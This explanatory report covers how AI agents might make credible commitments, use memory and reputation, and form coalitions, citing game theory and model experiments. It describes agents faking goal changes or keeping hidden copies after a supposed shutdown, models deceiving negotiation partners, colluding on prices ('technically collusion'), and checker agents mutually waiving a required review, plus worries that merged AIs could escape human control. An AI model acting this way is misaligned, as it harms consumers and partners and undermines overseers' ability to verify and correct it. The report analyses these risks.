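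| Fan and colleagues | Most of its weights | The task, the tools, and the input and output layers | The model, after seeing the result of a test |

Both experiments rewarded agents for doing tasks better. Neither tested whether a model could give itself a particular preference, such as a dislike of betraying cooperators, and show another agent that it had done so.

There also seem to be no published experiments in which agents changed their own goals or weights while bargaining. Wyse and colleagues let agents bind themselves, but only through outside contracts. The closest test is by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in which models rewrote their programs between stages, so a model might face a different program from the one it had read. However, the programs could also read each other's current code during play, which an agent could not do if it had to act without rechecking its partner.

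### Between the check and the action

After an agent passes an inspection, its owner could retrain it, replace it or give it a new prompt, or the agent could rewrite itself. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have adopted the loss of 3 and each has verified the other's change, but with probability *r* Column will return to its old goals before they play and then defect. Cooperating is then worth 3(1 − *r*) to Row, and defecting is worth 2(1 − *r*) + *r*, so Row does better by cooperating as long as *r* is below one half. But by its old goals, Column gains 2 from switching back, so Row should expect the switch unless something prevents it.

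An agent that has changed its goals may want to prevent a switch back. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent whose goals have really changed has no wish to restore the old ones. To cheat, the earlier version would have to plant something before the change, such as a hidden virus that later restores the old goals. The new version would then have a reason to search for the virus, and the effort of searching makes the change less attractive to begin with. Faking the change would serve the agent's old goals even better.

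Reputation is also a weaker safeguard when an agent can change its goals again. After breaking a promise, the agent could rewrite its goals to win back trust. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, so others can't rely as much on its concern for its reputation.

An agent might delete its old version to make a change irreversible, but it can't easily prove that no copy survives. Current methods make it especially easy to reverse a change. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps earlier versions in an archive, as does the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), another system of coding agents that edit their own source code. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, every session started from the original weights, and the edits applied only to test runs of the model.

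Deleting the original weights might not be enough, even if an agent could prove it had done so. Fan and colleagues also gave their model a copy of itself in which they had overwritten part of one matrix with noise. They told it only that some values were corrupted. Without seeing the original weights, the model located the damaged matrix and limited the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. An agent with this skill might be able to undo a change to its goals after deleting the original. But this damage was easy to spot, because the largest value in the matrix was 1,397 times the median. Training that made small adjustments to billions of weights would probably be much harder to reverse.

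For a change to be irreversible, the agent's owner would also have to be unable to undo it. The other side has to trust the owner as well if the owner can still retrain the agent, but if the owner gives up that ability, nobody can correct a mistake in the new goals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar objection to automatic devices, which can't adapt to events that nobody predicted. Binding the agent to use a checked network for only one decision would reduce the risk of uncorrectable mistakes, because the owner could still change everything else.

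### Copies and successors

A promise is of little value if the agent's copies are free to break it. Suppose Row counts a loss only when Row itself defects. It could then create a successor that doesn't count this loss and send it to play instead. The successor would defect and collect 5 for Row, at no loss to Row. The new goal therefore also has to cover what Row's copies and successors do.

If an agent changes its own goals to make a promise credible, whether its successors will share the new goal depends on the kind of goal. An agent that really wants more thumbtacks has a reason to build successors that want them too, by the reasoning that Everitt and colleagues formalised. An agent that only dislikes breaking its own word may not care whether its successor keeps it. A copy made before the change is also a problem, because it still has the old goals and inspecting the modified agent won't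 reveal that the copy exists. The other side would need to know which systems the agent controls, and the promise would have to name those systems or describe them clearly enough that the agent could not evade the promise by creating another.

An AI may also make a promise easier to trust by building a successor, such as an agent trained for a single bargain, while the other side watches. But AIs could also use successors to lock in incompatible demands.

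### Whether an agent could fake its good faith

In an online debate about bargaining between superintelligent AIs, one participant argued that an AI that could prove it would always cooperate could also fake the proof. Another replied that the AIs could build a joint successor without proving anything about their character. They could build it at a site that both monitored, transfer their resources to it gradually, and design each step so that cheating would help the other side. The first participant answered that the final step, in which both original AIs shut down, would still reward the one that kept running. This participant added, from experience in business, that almost every deal involves some cheating and that it takes a new form each time.

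The claim about faking is too strong if it refers to mathematical proofs, because no valid proof can show that a program will cooperate when it will in fact defect, however intelligent the agent that writes the proof. But an agent could give a valid proof about one program and then run another, or leave the defection to a successor that the proof doesn't cover. A partner therefore also needs evidence about which systems will act.

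Gradual transfers limit how much an agent can lose if that evidence is wrong. If each AI hands over 100 units of resources in ten equal steps, and each waits for the other to complete a step before starting the next, an AI that cheats can keep at most 10 units more than it should. The last step is still vulnerable to cheating, because no later transfer depends on it.

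## Persistent memory and reputation

If agents may always deal with each other again, their dealings have no known last step, unlike a gradual transfer of resources. Each agent can therefore punish cheating later if it remembers who cheated.

### How memory replaces enforcement

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they will play another. Both cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect. An agent that defects gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which equals 1 when *δ* is 0.5, so cooperation is an equilibrium if *δ* is at least 0.5. If the agents know which round is the last, reasoning backwards from it rules out cooperation in every round, as in the centipede game.

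That threshold assumes that agents never forget. Suppose an agent remembers a defection only with probability *m*, and otherwise carries on as if nothing had happened. The expected loss from defecting falls to 2*m* per later round, so *δ* must be at least 1/(1 + *m*).

| Chance that a defection is remembered | Lowest chance of meeting again that supports cooperation | Expected number of later rounds |
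|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |

### Reputation among strangers

An agent that never meets the same partner twice can't later punish one that cheated it, so it depends on what others remember. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) studies this with a game in which one agent can give something up to help another, who gains more than the helper loses. In the next round, the helper becomes the recipient and is paired with a different agent.

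Theory predicts that nobody helps if only the two agents involved know what happened. Helping can be an equilibrium if recipients publicly report how others treated them and agents value the next round enough. Suppose helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 4. An agent that refuses keeps 1 unit now but forfeits 4 in the next round, so a payoff in the next round must be worth at least a quarter as much as the same payoff now. Even with public reports, universal refusal remains an equilibrium.

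Without public messages, six of the eight models never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. With messages, the models helped between 60% and 100% of the time. When the game had a known last round, models trained to reason step by step mostly refused to help even with messages, as theory predicts. Each agent decided whether to help only four times per run.

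The messages were useful even when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the accusations with their own experience.

Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention for what the digits meant. Reputation also helped much less in *CoopEval*, where models saw records of past play without comments. Comments may help because the same action can have different motives. For example, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks like a cheat itself to anyone who doesn't know about the earlier cheating. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues showing that standard rules for judging such cases can become unstable when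 agents hold different private records.

### Keeping a record attached to a name

A bad record does not deter anyone who can get a new name for free. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem for early internet communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random and can see the full history of every name. Some players leave after each round, and newcomers replace them. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

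With permanent names, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous round. With free new names, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. The community can prevent this by having established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A cheat who changes names must then go through this treatment again.

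Defecting against newcomers also hurts the honest ones. If 10% of players leave each round, established players must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff drops from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

Charging for each name would avoid the need for dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Encryption can stop the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the limit of one pseudonym per community would have to apply to owners, because an owner can start a new agent at almost no cost.

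Many agents may also share a single name. If 1,000 copies work for one company under one name, one copy's defection reduces trust in all of them. A copy that cares about the company's total earnings therefore has a reason to cooperate even with a partner it will never meet again. If the copies work for different users, a copy that cheats gets the whole gain for its own user, while the other users bear most of the damage.

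An update can change an agent without changing the record attached to its name. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested something similar with three recent models. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that required them to see a complete log, but the log was too long to send. A reward led them to accept each other's work anyway. Once they were doing this regularly, Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped one agent's memory but kept its name.

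The wiped agent followed the rule and never accepted its partner's work. The partner still accepted the wiped agent's work in 73%, 99% or 56% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-6-Luna behaved the same way even after a notice that its partner was new. The partner may have learned that a summary was good enough from anyone, rather than learning to trust the name. Either way, an agent that doesn't adjust when its partner changes would be easy to exploit.

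### What longer memory does to language models

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. An agent built on one typically remembers past dealings through text that its software stores and puts back into the prompt. The text may be a full transcript, a summary or a set of notes that the software searches. The operator can change what the agent remembers by editing or deleting this text.

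*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The study used seven open models, all weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The table shows how often four of these models cooperated.

| Model and game | No memory | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
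|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout, traveler's dilemma | 35% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

A little memory usually helped a great deal, which fits the theory. An agent needs to remember only the last round to play tit for tat, and steady cooperation is the best response to that strategy whenever the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

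Liu and colleagues report that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. But the 18 are the combinations in which cooperation did not stay at or above 95%, and some of them barely changed. For example, Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell only from 37.8% with two rounds of memory to 34.8% with 80. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost every time, regardless of memory length.

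A long memory can do harm if agents don't forgive mistakes. If an accidental defection occurs in 1% of rounds and both agents punish it forever, the chance that they are still cooperating after 500 rounds is below 1%. The content of the models' memories mattered more than the length. In the trust game, the researchers kept the 80-round record but replaced all but the last two rounds with invented cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered in all five models they tested.

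Written reasoning often made the problem worse. Llama 3.3 70B, in the game where it had the most trouble, always cooperated at 80 rounds when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. The type of reasoning also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. At 80 rounds, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever its partner did.

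Memory may make little difference when the problem is coordination rather than cheating. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents had to avoid blocking one another's access to shared resources. They deadlocked in 90% of runs without memory, 85% when they remembered three steps and 90% when they remembered five. With only 20 runs per memory length, the test could have missed a modest effect.

The invented records also show what an operator or a hacker could achieve by editing an agent's memory. A few false entries might make the agent trust a cheat again or mistake an honest partner for a cheat, so important records should be kept where neither side can alter them. Deleting memories may have less predictable effects. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended the learned practice every time. When only their messages, private notes or stated reasons were deleted, the practice continued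 in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

### A reputation for never conceding

Memory can support stubbornness as well as cooperation. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players dividing a pie when each has a small chance of being a type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary player can gain by imitating this type, because the longer it holds out, the more the other player suspects that it will never give in.

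Suppose that both players demand 60 out of 100, and that each day of delay reduces whatever they eventually get by 5%. If Row concedes now, it gets 40, so it loses about 2 by waiting a day. If Column concedes, Row gets 60, which is 20 more than it would get by conceding. Row is therefore willing to wait only if Column has about a 10% chance of conceding each day, and the same is true for Column. On average, they reach a deal after about five days, when delay has destroyed roughly a fifth of the total. An ordinary player expects to get 40, the same as it would get by conceding immediately.

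The delay disappears if players can imitate many different demands and real stubbornness is extremely rare. The more patient player then gets the larger share. A player who loses half as much from delay as the other gets two-thirds. Levin (2006) notes in *Bargaining and Reputation* that the outcome in earlier models depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them. Abreu and Gul prove that these details stop mattering once both sides can make offers very often, as AI agents could.

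Forgetting can prevent an opponent from building this kind of reputation. *Conditional Recall* describes a buyer and seller who each hold out for 80% of the gains from selling a rug. If the buyer visibly keeps forgetting how long they have been bargaining, the seller can't build a reputation for stubbornness by waiting, and concedes in the paper's equilibrium. A software agent could do something similar by restarting from the same saved state before each reply. Only the buyer has this ability in the example, though. If both sides had it, both might hold out, as in a commitment race.

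Forgetting may also work only if a whole group does it. In another example from the paper, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, which frightens the next owner into paying more. One owner gains nothing by forgetting the earlier murders, because the gang would still kill to frighten the others. If all the owners visibly forget, killing no longer builds a reputation, and the gang accepts small payments.

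### Encounters that may be simulations

An agent that others can copy and run may not know whether an encounter is real or simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this uncertainty can have the same effect as repeated interactions.

Suppose two agents will play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, but a device first simulates their encounter and shows them the result. A single simulation doesn't stop them from defecting, because agents who have just watched it know that they are real. So the device lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and adds each further level with probability *p*. Agents can see every level below them but can't tell whether there are any above.

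Both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent considering defection is real with probability 1 − *p*, and would then get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and the agents above will see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 1 each instead of 3. If the agents care only about real payoffs, they do best to cooperate when *p* is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for the chance of meeting again.

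Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are equivalent in any game, including games with more than two players, so simulation also allows the unfair equilibria of repeated games. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of levels below is divisible by ten. Cooperation fails with a fixed number of levels for the same reason it fails with a known last round, because the agents can count the levels and work out that they themselves are real.

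The method depends on agents being unable to recognise the real encounter. Kovarik and colleagues give an example where this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile, whom both trust, to donate up to $100,000 for them. Each submits a program whose only input is the donations made in lower simulations and whose output is an amount to donate, so nothing in the input could reveal which run is real. If the agents had to make the payments through their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would also have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

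One-sided simulation also has limits. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) more realistically assumes that the simulator can't predict the other player's random choices. Simulation can still increase cooperation in some games of trust, such as those where the simulator can choose how far to trust the other player. It doesn't help if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

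### Agents that can prove they have forgotten

A buyer wants to examine information before paying for it, but after examining it, the buyer already has it and no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* argues that an agent able to prove that it has forgotten something could solve the problem. The sale could use trusted hardware, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner.

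1. The buyer puts the payment in escrow and loads an agent onto the hardware.
2. Attestation shows the seller which software is running and that it will delete the secret unless the sale goes through.
3. The seller sends in the secret, and the agent evaluates it.
4. If the agent accepts, the seller receives the payment and the buyer receives the secret. If not, the hardware deletes the secret and reports only the refusal.

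Even a refusal reveals a little about the secret, and a buyer who sends in many agents with different questions might piece it together from their answers. One-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets, could prevent this.

Provable forgetting can also help the seller and hurt the customer. In another example, a customer can buy the same product on each of two days. The most they would pay is the same both days and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers the first day charges 0.3. If the customer buys, the seller charges 0.6 the next day, and otherwise 0.3 again. Customers who would pay more than 0.3 but less than 0.6 therefore refuse on the first day to keep the price low. The seller earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A seller who provably forgets can charge 0.5 both days and earn an average of 0.5, but the customer's average gain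 falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

Current hardware makes some of this practical. *Conditional Recall* cites tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which protecting the data slowed the system by no more than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from trusted hardware by timing operations or observing which parts of memory a program uses. The hardware also can't prove that nobody kept a copy elsewhere, so the seller has to make sure the secret reaches the buyer only through the protected system.

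## Coalitions that hold

Most of the bargaining covered so far involves two agents, so neither can make a deal without the other. With three or more, some agents can make a deal that leaves the others worse off. A coalition holds if its members stay even when an outsider offers one of them better terms. The game theorists Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik devised a four-player game, So Long Sucker, in which coalitions rarely hold. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) describes it as a game of temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal.

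### Three agents and a majority vote

Suppose agents A, B and C divide 100 by majority vote, and each cares only about its own share. Any two of them can pass any division. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can break up the pair by offering A 60. Whichever agent is left out can then make a new offer.

| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C tempts A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
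| B tempts C | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A tempts B | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Each row gives two agents more than the row above, so the bargaining never settles. An equal split doesn't settle it either, because any two agents would rather take 50 each than 33.3.

The core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting on its own. Here, any pair can secure 100, so in a core division every pair would have to hold at least 100. The three pairs' holdings would then add up to at least 300, which counts each agent twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150. There is only 100 to divide, so the core is empty. If the vote had to be unanimous, no pair could secure anything alone, and every division of the full 100 would be in the core.

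A and B can end the cycle by committing to an even split. Suppose each posts a deposit of 50 that it loses if it votes for any other division. C can offer A at most 100, which leaves A with 50 after losing the deposit, no more than A gets from the even split. The same holds for B, so A and B keep 50 each and C gets nothing.

Since C has no way back in, every agent wants to be in the first pair to bind itself. Suppose chance picks one agent to make a binding offer, and picks again if nobody accepts. The agents are in identical positions, so each can expect an average of 33.3 from waiting. The proposer can therefore offer one partner 33.3 and keep 66.7. If A is always the fastest to make an offer, B and C do even worse. Each fears that A will choose the other, so they undercut each other until A keeps almost everything.

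The order of offers can matter just as much when everyone gets a turn. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example with three proposers. As an illustration, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each make one proposal, in that order, for dividing 100. If all three fail, Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 30. In the last round, Carol would offer Alice 20 for her vote. Bob can make Alice the same offer a round earlier, which leaves Carol with nothing. Carol therefore gains nothing by waiting, so Alice can win her vote in the first round and keep the whole 100.

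The study's main hypothesis is that people faced with this much complexity make and support more equal proposals. A weak player who wrongly feels strong will also reject an exploitative offer, so the proposer doesn't benefit from making one. Agents that reliably reason three rounds ahead would lose this accidental protection against exploitation.

### Binding and checking a whole group

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strong Nash equilibrium, a concept that goes back to Aumann, also requires that no group can benefit all its members by changing strategies together. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because players who both defect would gain by switching to cooperation together.

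When players can only talk, though, they wouldn't make that joint switch, because each would break the pact. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) describes a weaker test, coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts only self-enforcing group deviations. Mutual defection passes this test. Once the players can sign a binding contract, they can make the joint switch, so the capacity to bind a group can upset an existing arrangement, such as mutual defection, as well as secure a new one.

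Ordinary games rarely have strong equilibria, which are outcomes that resist deviations by groups of players. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) showed that mediators, which act for the players who delegate to them, can create such outcomes in a much wider range of games.

A mediator can make cooperation hold in the public goods game from the promise experiments. With three players, each gets 7.5 if all contribute their five tokens and 5 if nobody contributes. Suppose the mediator contributes all the tokens if all three players delegate to it, and otherwise contributes nothing for those who do. A player who leaves alone gets at most 5. Two players who leave together average 5, because each token they contribute returns half a token to each of them. If all three leave together, they can't all do better, since the most they can produce is 22.5, or 7.5 each.

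But no mediator can make an equal split of the 100 stable under majority voting. If A and B leave, they have enough votes to take everything, and the mediator can cast only C's vote. Mediators help when the members who leave need something from those who stay.

A mediator's effectiveness also depends on what it knows. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different information and found a natural class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups.

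Agents might try to replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves (cheap talk). *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) proves that in some games a mediator can support a group-resistant equilibrium that cheap talk cannot reproduce. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites a more positive result for settings where messages may arrive late. Players can do without the mediator if they can punish deviations and the total number of players is more than three times the size of the largest group that might deviate, as with ten agents and groups of three.

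Inspection becomes harder as a group grows. If each of ten agents checks the other nine, the group needs 90 checks. If each partner that passes has a 95% chance of being honest, independently of the others, the chance that all nine are honest is only 63%. An agreement that collapses when one member cheats would therefore fail too often. A mediator reduces the work to ten checks, because each agent examines only the mediator's program, but one undetected flaw in that program affects everyone.

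### Merging into one agent

A and B could go further than posting deposits and become one agent. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that do. The companies can trade, but then they must haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because of hidden information. They can also merge, but then the owners must keep making sure that the staff serve their interests. Dai argued that AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI to serve a weighted average of their utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.

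With the gradual transfer of resources that others later suggested, the merger would go roughly like this:

1. The two AIs agree on how much weight each one's goals will have.
2. They build the new AI together, and each checks that it will pursue the agreed mixture.
3. They transfer their information and assets to it in small steps.
4. The original AIs shut down.

Dai expected the check in the second step to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. The check also has to succeed only once, whereas trading partners have to keep enforcing their contracts. After a merger, C has no separate member to tempt away.

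The AIs must also bargain over the weights, which don't translate directly into shares. Suppose the new AI divides 100 units of computing power between two goals, and each original AI's utility is the square root of the units spent on its goal. With equal weights, each goal gets 50 units. With weights of 60% and 40%, the split is about 69 to 31. If utility is instead directly proportional to the units, a goal with a weight of 51% gets all 100. The AIs must also agree on a common scale for utility, because multiplying one AI's utility numbers by ten has the same effect as giving it ten times the weight.

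Dai concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might all adopt a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process could stop when two blocs remain, because there would be no third party left to verify the change.

Critics point out that today's AI systems are neural networks without explicit utility functions to average. They compare AIs trying to coordinate by reading each other's weights to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Some doubt that even near-copies would cooperate automatically, because copies working for different people could serve different interests.

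Supporters of the idea reply that AIs could negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it without writing down a utility function. They also expect AIs that improve themselves to develop more explicit and stable goals, partly because such goals make coordination easier. Both replies are about what later systems might do, and no current AIs can merge in Dai's sense.

AIs may also find it easier to go back on a merger because they are software. An AI that shuts down in front of its partner may have left a copy running elsewhere, and if that copy regains control of the assets, the partner has given up its independence for nothing.

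### Alliances among current models

Models already benefit from alliances they can't enforce. In the conquest game run by O'Neill and colleagues, four players compete for 12 territories, and the first to capture two secretly assigned regions wins. Since only one player can win, no alliance can last to the end. Model-based agents won 22.2% of games when they could negotiate freely and 12.3% when they couldn't negotiate.

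Instructing an agent to deceive where necessary also raised its win rate, to 32.7%. The agent sent deceptive messages in 83% of its negotiations but still kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%. In one game, a player formed alliances with two rivals, persuaded one to attack the other, pretended to forgive a later betrayal and won by attacking its remaining ally. The deceptive agent's opponents had no such instruction, so the result doesn't show that deception would help if every player used it. Human players kept about the same share of their agreements as the models did.

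Agents told to work with only one opponent kept 77% of their agreements, up from 71%. Their win rate fell from 22.2% to 16.7%, although the drop could be chance. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that future work add penalties for broken deals, which would test whether agents still switch allies so freely when leaving is penalized.

Another experiment, in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), tested whether models can sort themselves into stable groups, where no single agent prefers to join another group or work alone. It ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, all old models by late 2026. The agents had different skills, and a group's value depended on its best member in each skill, minus a penalty for coordination.

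| Method | Stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 41.8% |
| Simple matching rule that picks the best immediate option | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Prompt that guides the agent through comparing coalitions | 73.2% |

Structured reasoning clearly helped, partly because it made the agents' choices more consistent. But the test is much easier than holding a coalition together against a rival offer. Members share a group's value equally, so an outsider can't bribe one of them, and the test doesn't check whether several members would leave together. A stable arrangement may also contain no coalition. In the paper's worked example, agents get about 0.10 each in a group of two and about 0.02 each in a group of three, but by the same formula each would get at least 0.30 alone.

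### Price cartels

In a cartel, competing sellers agree to keep prices high. The group earns more, but each member can earn more still by undercutting the others. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the testing company Andon Labs. They had 20 models run simulated vending machine businesses for a year and told them to maximise profit. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. When one member discovered another undercutting the agreed prices, it called this a "declaration of war", and the cartel broke up.

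A later Andon Labs simulation put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in the same market. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 300 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. Each cartel member earns $65 a day at $2.15, but a member that cheats by charging $2.14 sells to everyone and earns $192. To make one day's cheating unprofitable, each member would have to post a deposit of more than $127, which it would forfeit if it cheated. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, but a smart contract with access to the prices might.

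Models differ in how readily they join cartels. In five earlier runs described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price collusion. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan was "technically collusion", then went ahead with it.

Cartels also get harder to sustain as they grow. If undercutting captures the whole market for one round and then ends the cartel, cheating earns a member of a two-seller cartel one extra round of its usual profit, and a member of a five-seller cartel four. For cooperation to be worthwhile, members therefore need to expect at least one later round with two sellers and four with five. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents that were based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and repeatedly set prices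 without sending messages.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two, both told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| Three, all told to value long-run profit | 36% |
| Four, all told to value long-run profit | 11% |
| Five, all told to value long-run profit | 3% |
| Two, one of them focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two, using a larger and a smaller model | 21% |

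Groups of five sellers never sustained high prices. Groups of three raised prices more than pairs did, but took longer, so prices don't fall steadily as the number of sellers grows. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The fall from 22% to 7% when one seller had less data suggests that better inspection would strengthen cartels, since members can punish only the cheating they can see.

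High prices alone don't prove that a coalition would survive cheating. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, made one seller cut its price by 10% in the copy, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. Any profit-seeking rival will lower its price somewhat after such a cut, so they counted only larger responses as punishment.

Of nine models prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It matched a rival's price cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its immediate profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

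Tran and Yu also trained small models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. One version trained against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the pair trained against the copying rival, a seller that cut its price by 10% gained, because the other ignored the cut. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the cut, and the seller that made it lost money.

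Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that enforced their high prices in this way, and even those pairs didn't deter cuts of up to 5%. None of the models learned on their own to start a costly price war to deter cheating, because they almost never tried one. Agents with binding contracts wouldn't need to learn this, since the contract would penalize cheating.

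### People outside the coalition

In the public goods game, a coalition that holds makes every player better off. In the majority vote, the pair gains only what the third agent loses, and in a cartel, customers pay for the sellers' gains. The members' success is therefore weak evidence that a coalition is good overall.

Some experiments measure the harm to outsiders directly. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents a joint task and measures how far a subgroup pursues its own aim at the expense of the shared one. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers pairs of agents a private channel or shared strategic hints, and counts the result as collusion if the pair gains while others lose. In the bluffing game Liar's Bar, the hints are to leave a partner's suspected bluffs unchallenged and challenge the other players instead.

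Reversing the methods that strengthen useful coalitions may weaken harmful ones. Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could restrict data-sharing between sellers and encourage a variety of pricing algorithms. Tran and Yu note that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from prices that are high because agents misread their market. Breaking up an agreement would achieve nothing in the second case.

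Merged AIs could leave all of humanity outside their coalition. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the laws that kept peace among the machines also protected human property. In 2019, Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that merged AIs would need no laws to keep peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on such laws to protect them.

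Others doubt that this would happen suddenly. They expect AIs' ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to vary between systems, which would give people time to notice power concentrating and respond. They also point out that powerful agents often do better by obeying the law than by fighting, even when some of them can coordinate especially well. But AIs may not need to merge to displace people. The Spanish conquistadors fought one another while conquering the Americas.

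Dai also saw a conflict between merging and keeping AIs under human control. If people can shut down or change an AI and its successors, it may be unable to merge with an AI that nobody can shut down, because the merger would put the partner's goals under human control too. The controllable AI would then miss the gains from merging and might lose out to AIs that can merge.

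## Which findings should carry over, and how to test it

The vending machine cartel might have lasted if its members could have posted deposits instead of only exchanging emails. Cases like this suggest a general argument against applying today's findings to agents with the five capacities:

1. An experiment measures how models behave with a given set of moves.
2. New capacities add moves.
3. An agent's best response depends on the moves available to it and to others.
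4. So a result from an experiment without the new capacities need not hold once agents have them.

The conclusion is modest because it means only that a result isn't guaranteed to hold. Whether it does depends on how well each premise fits the experiment.

### How far the premises hold

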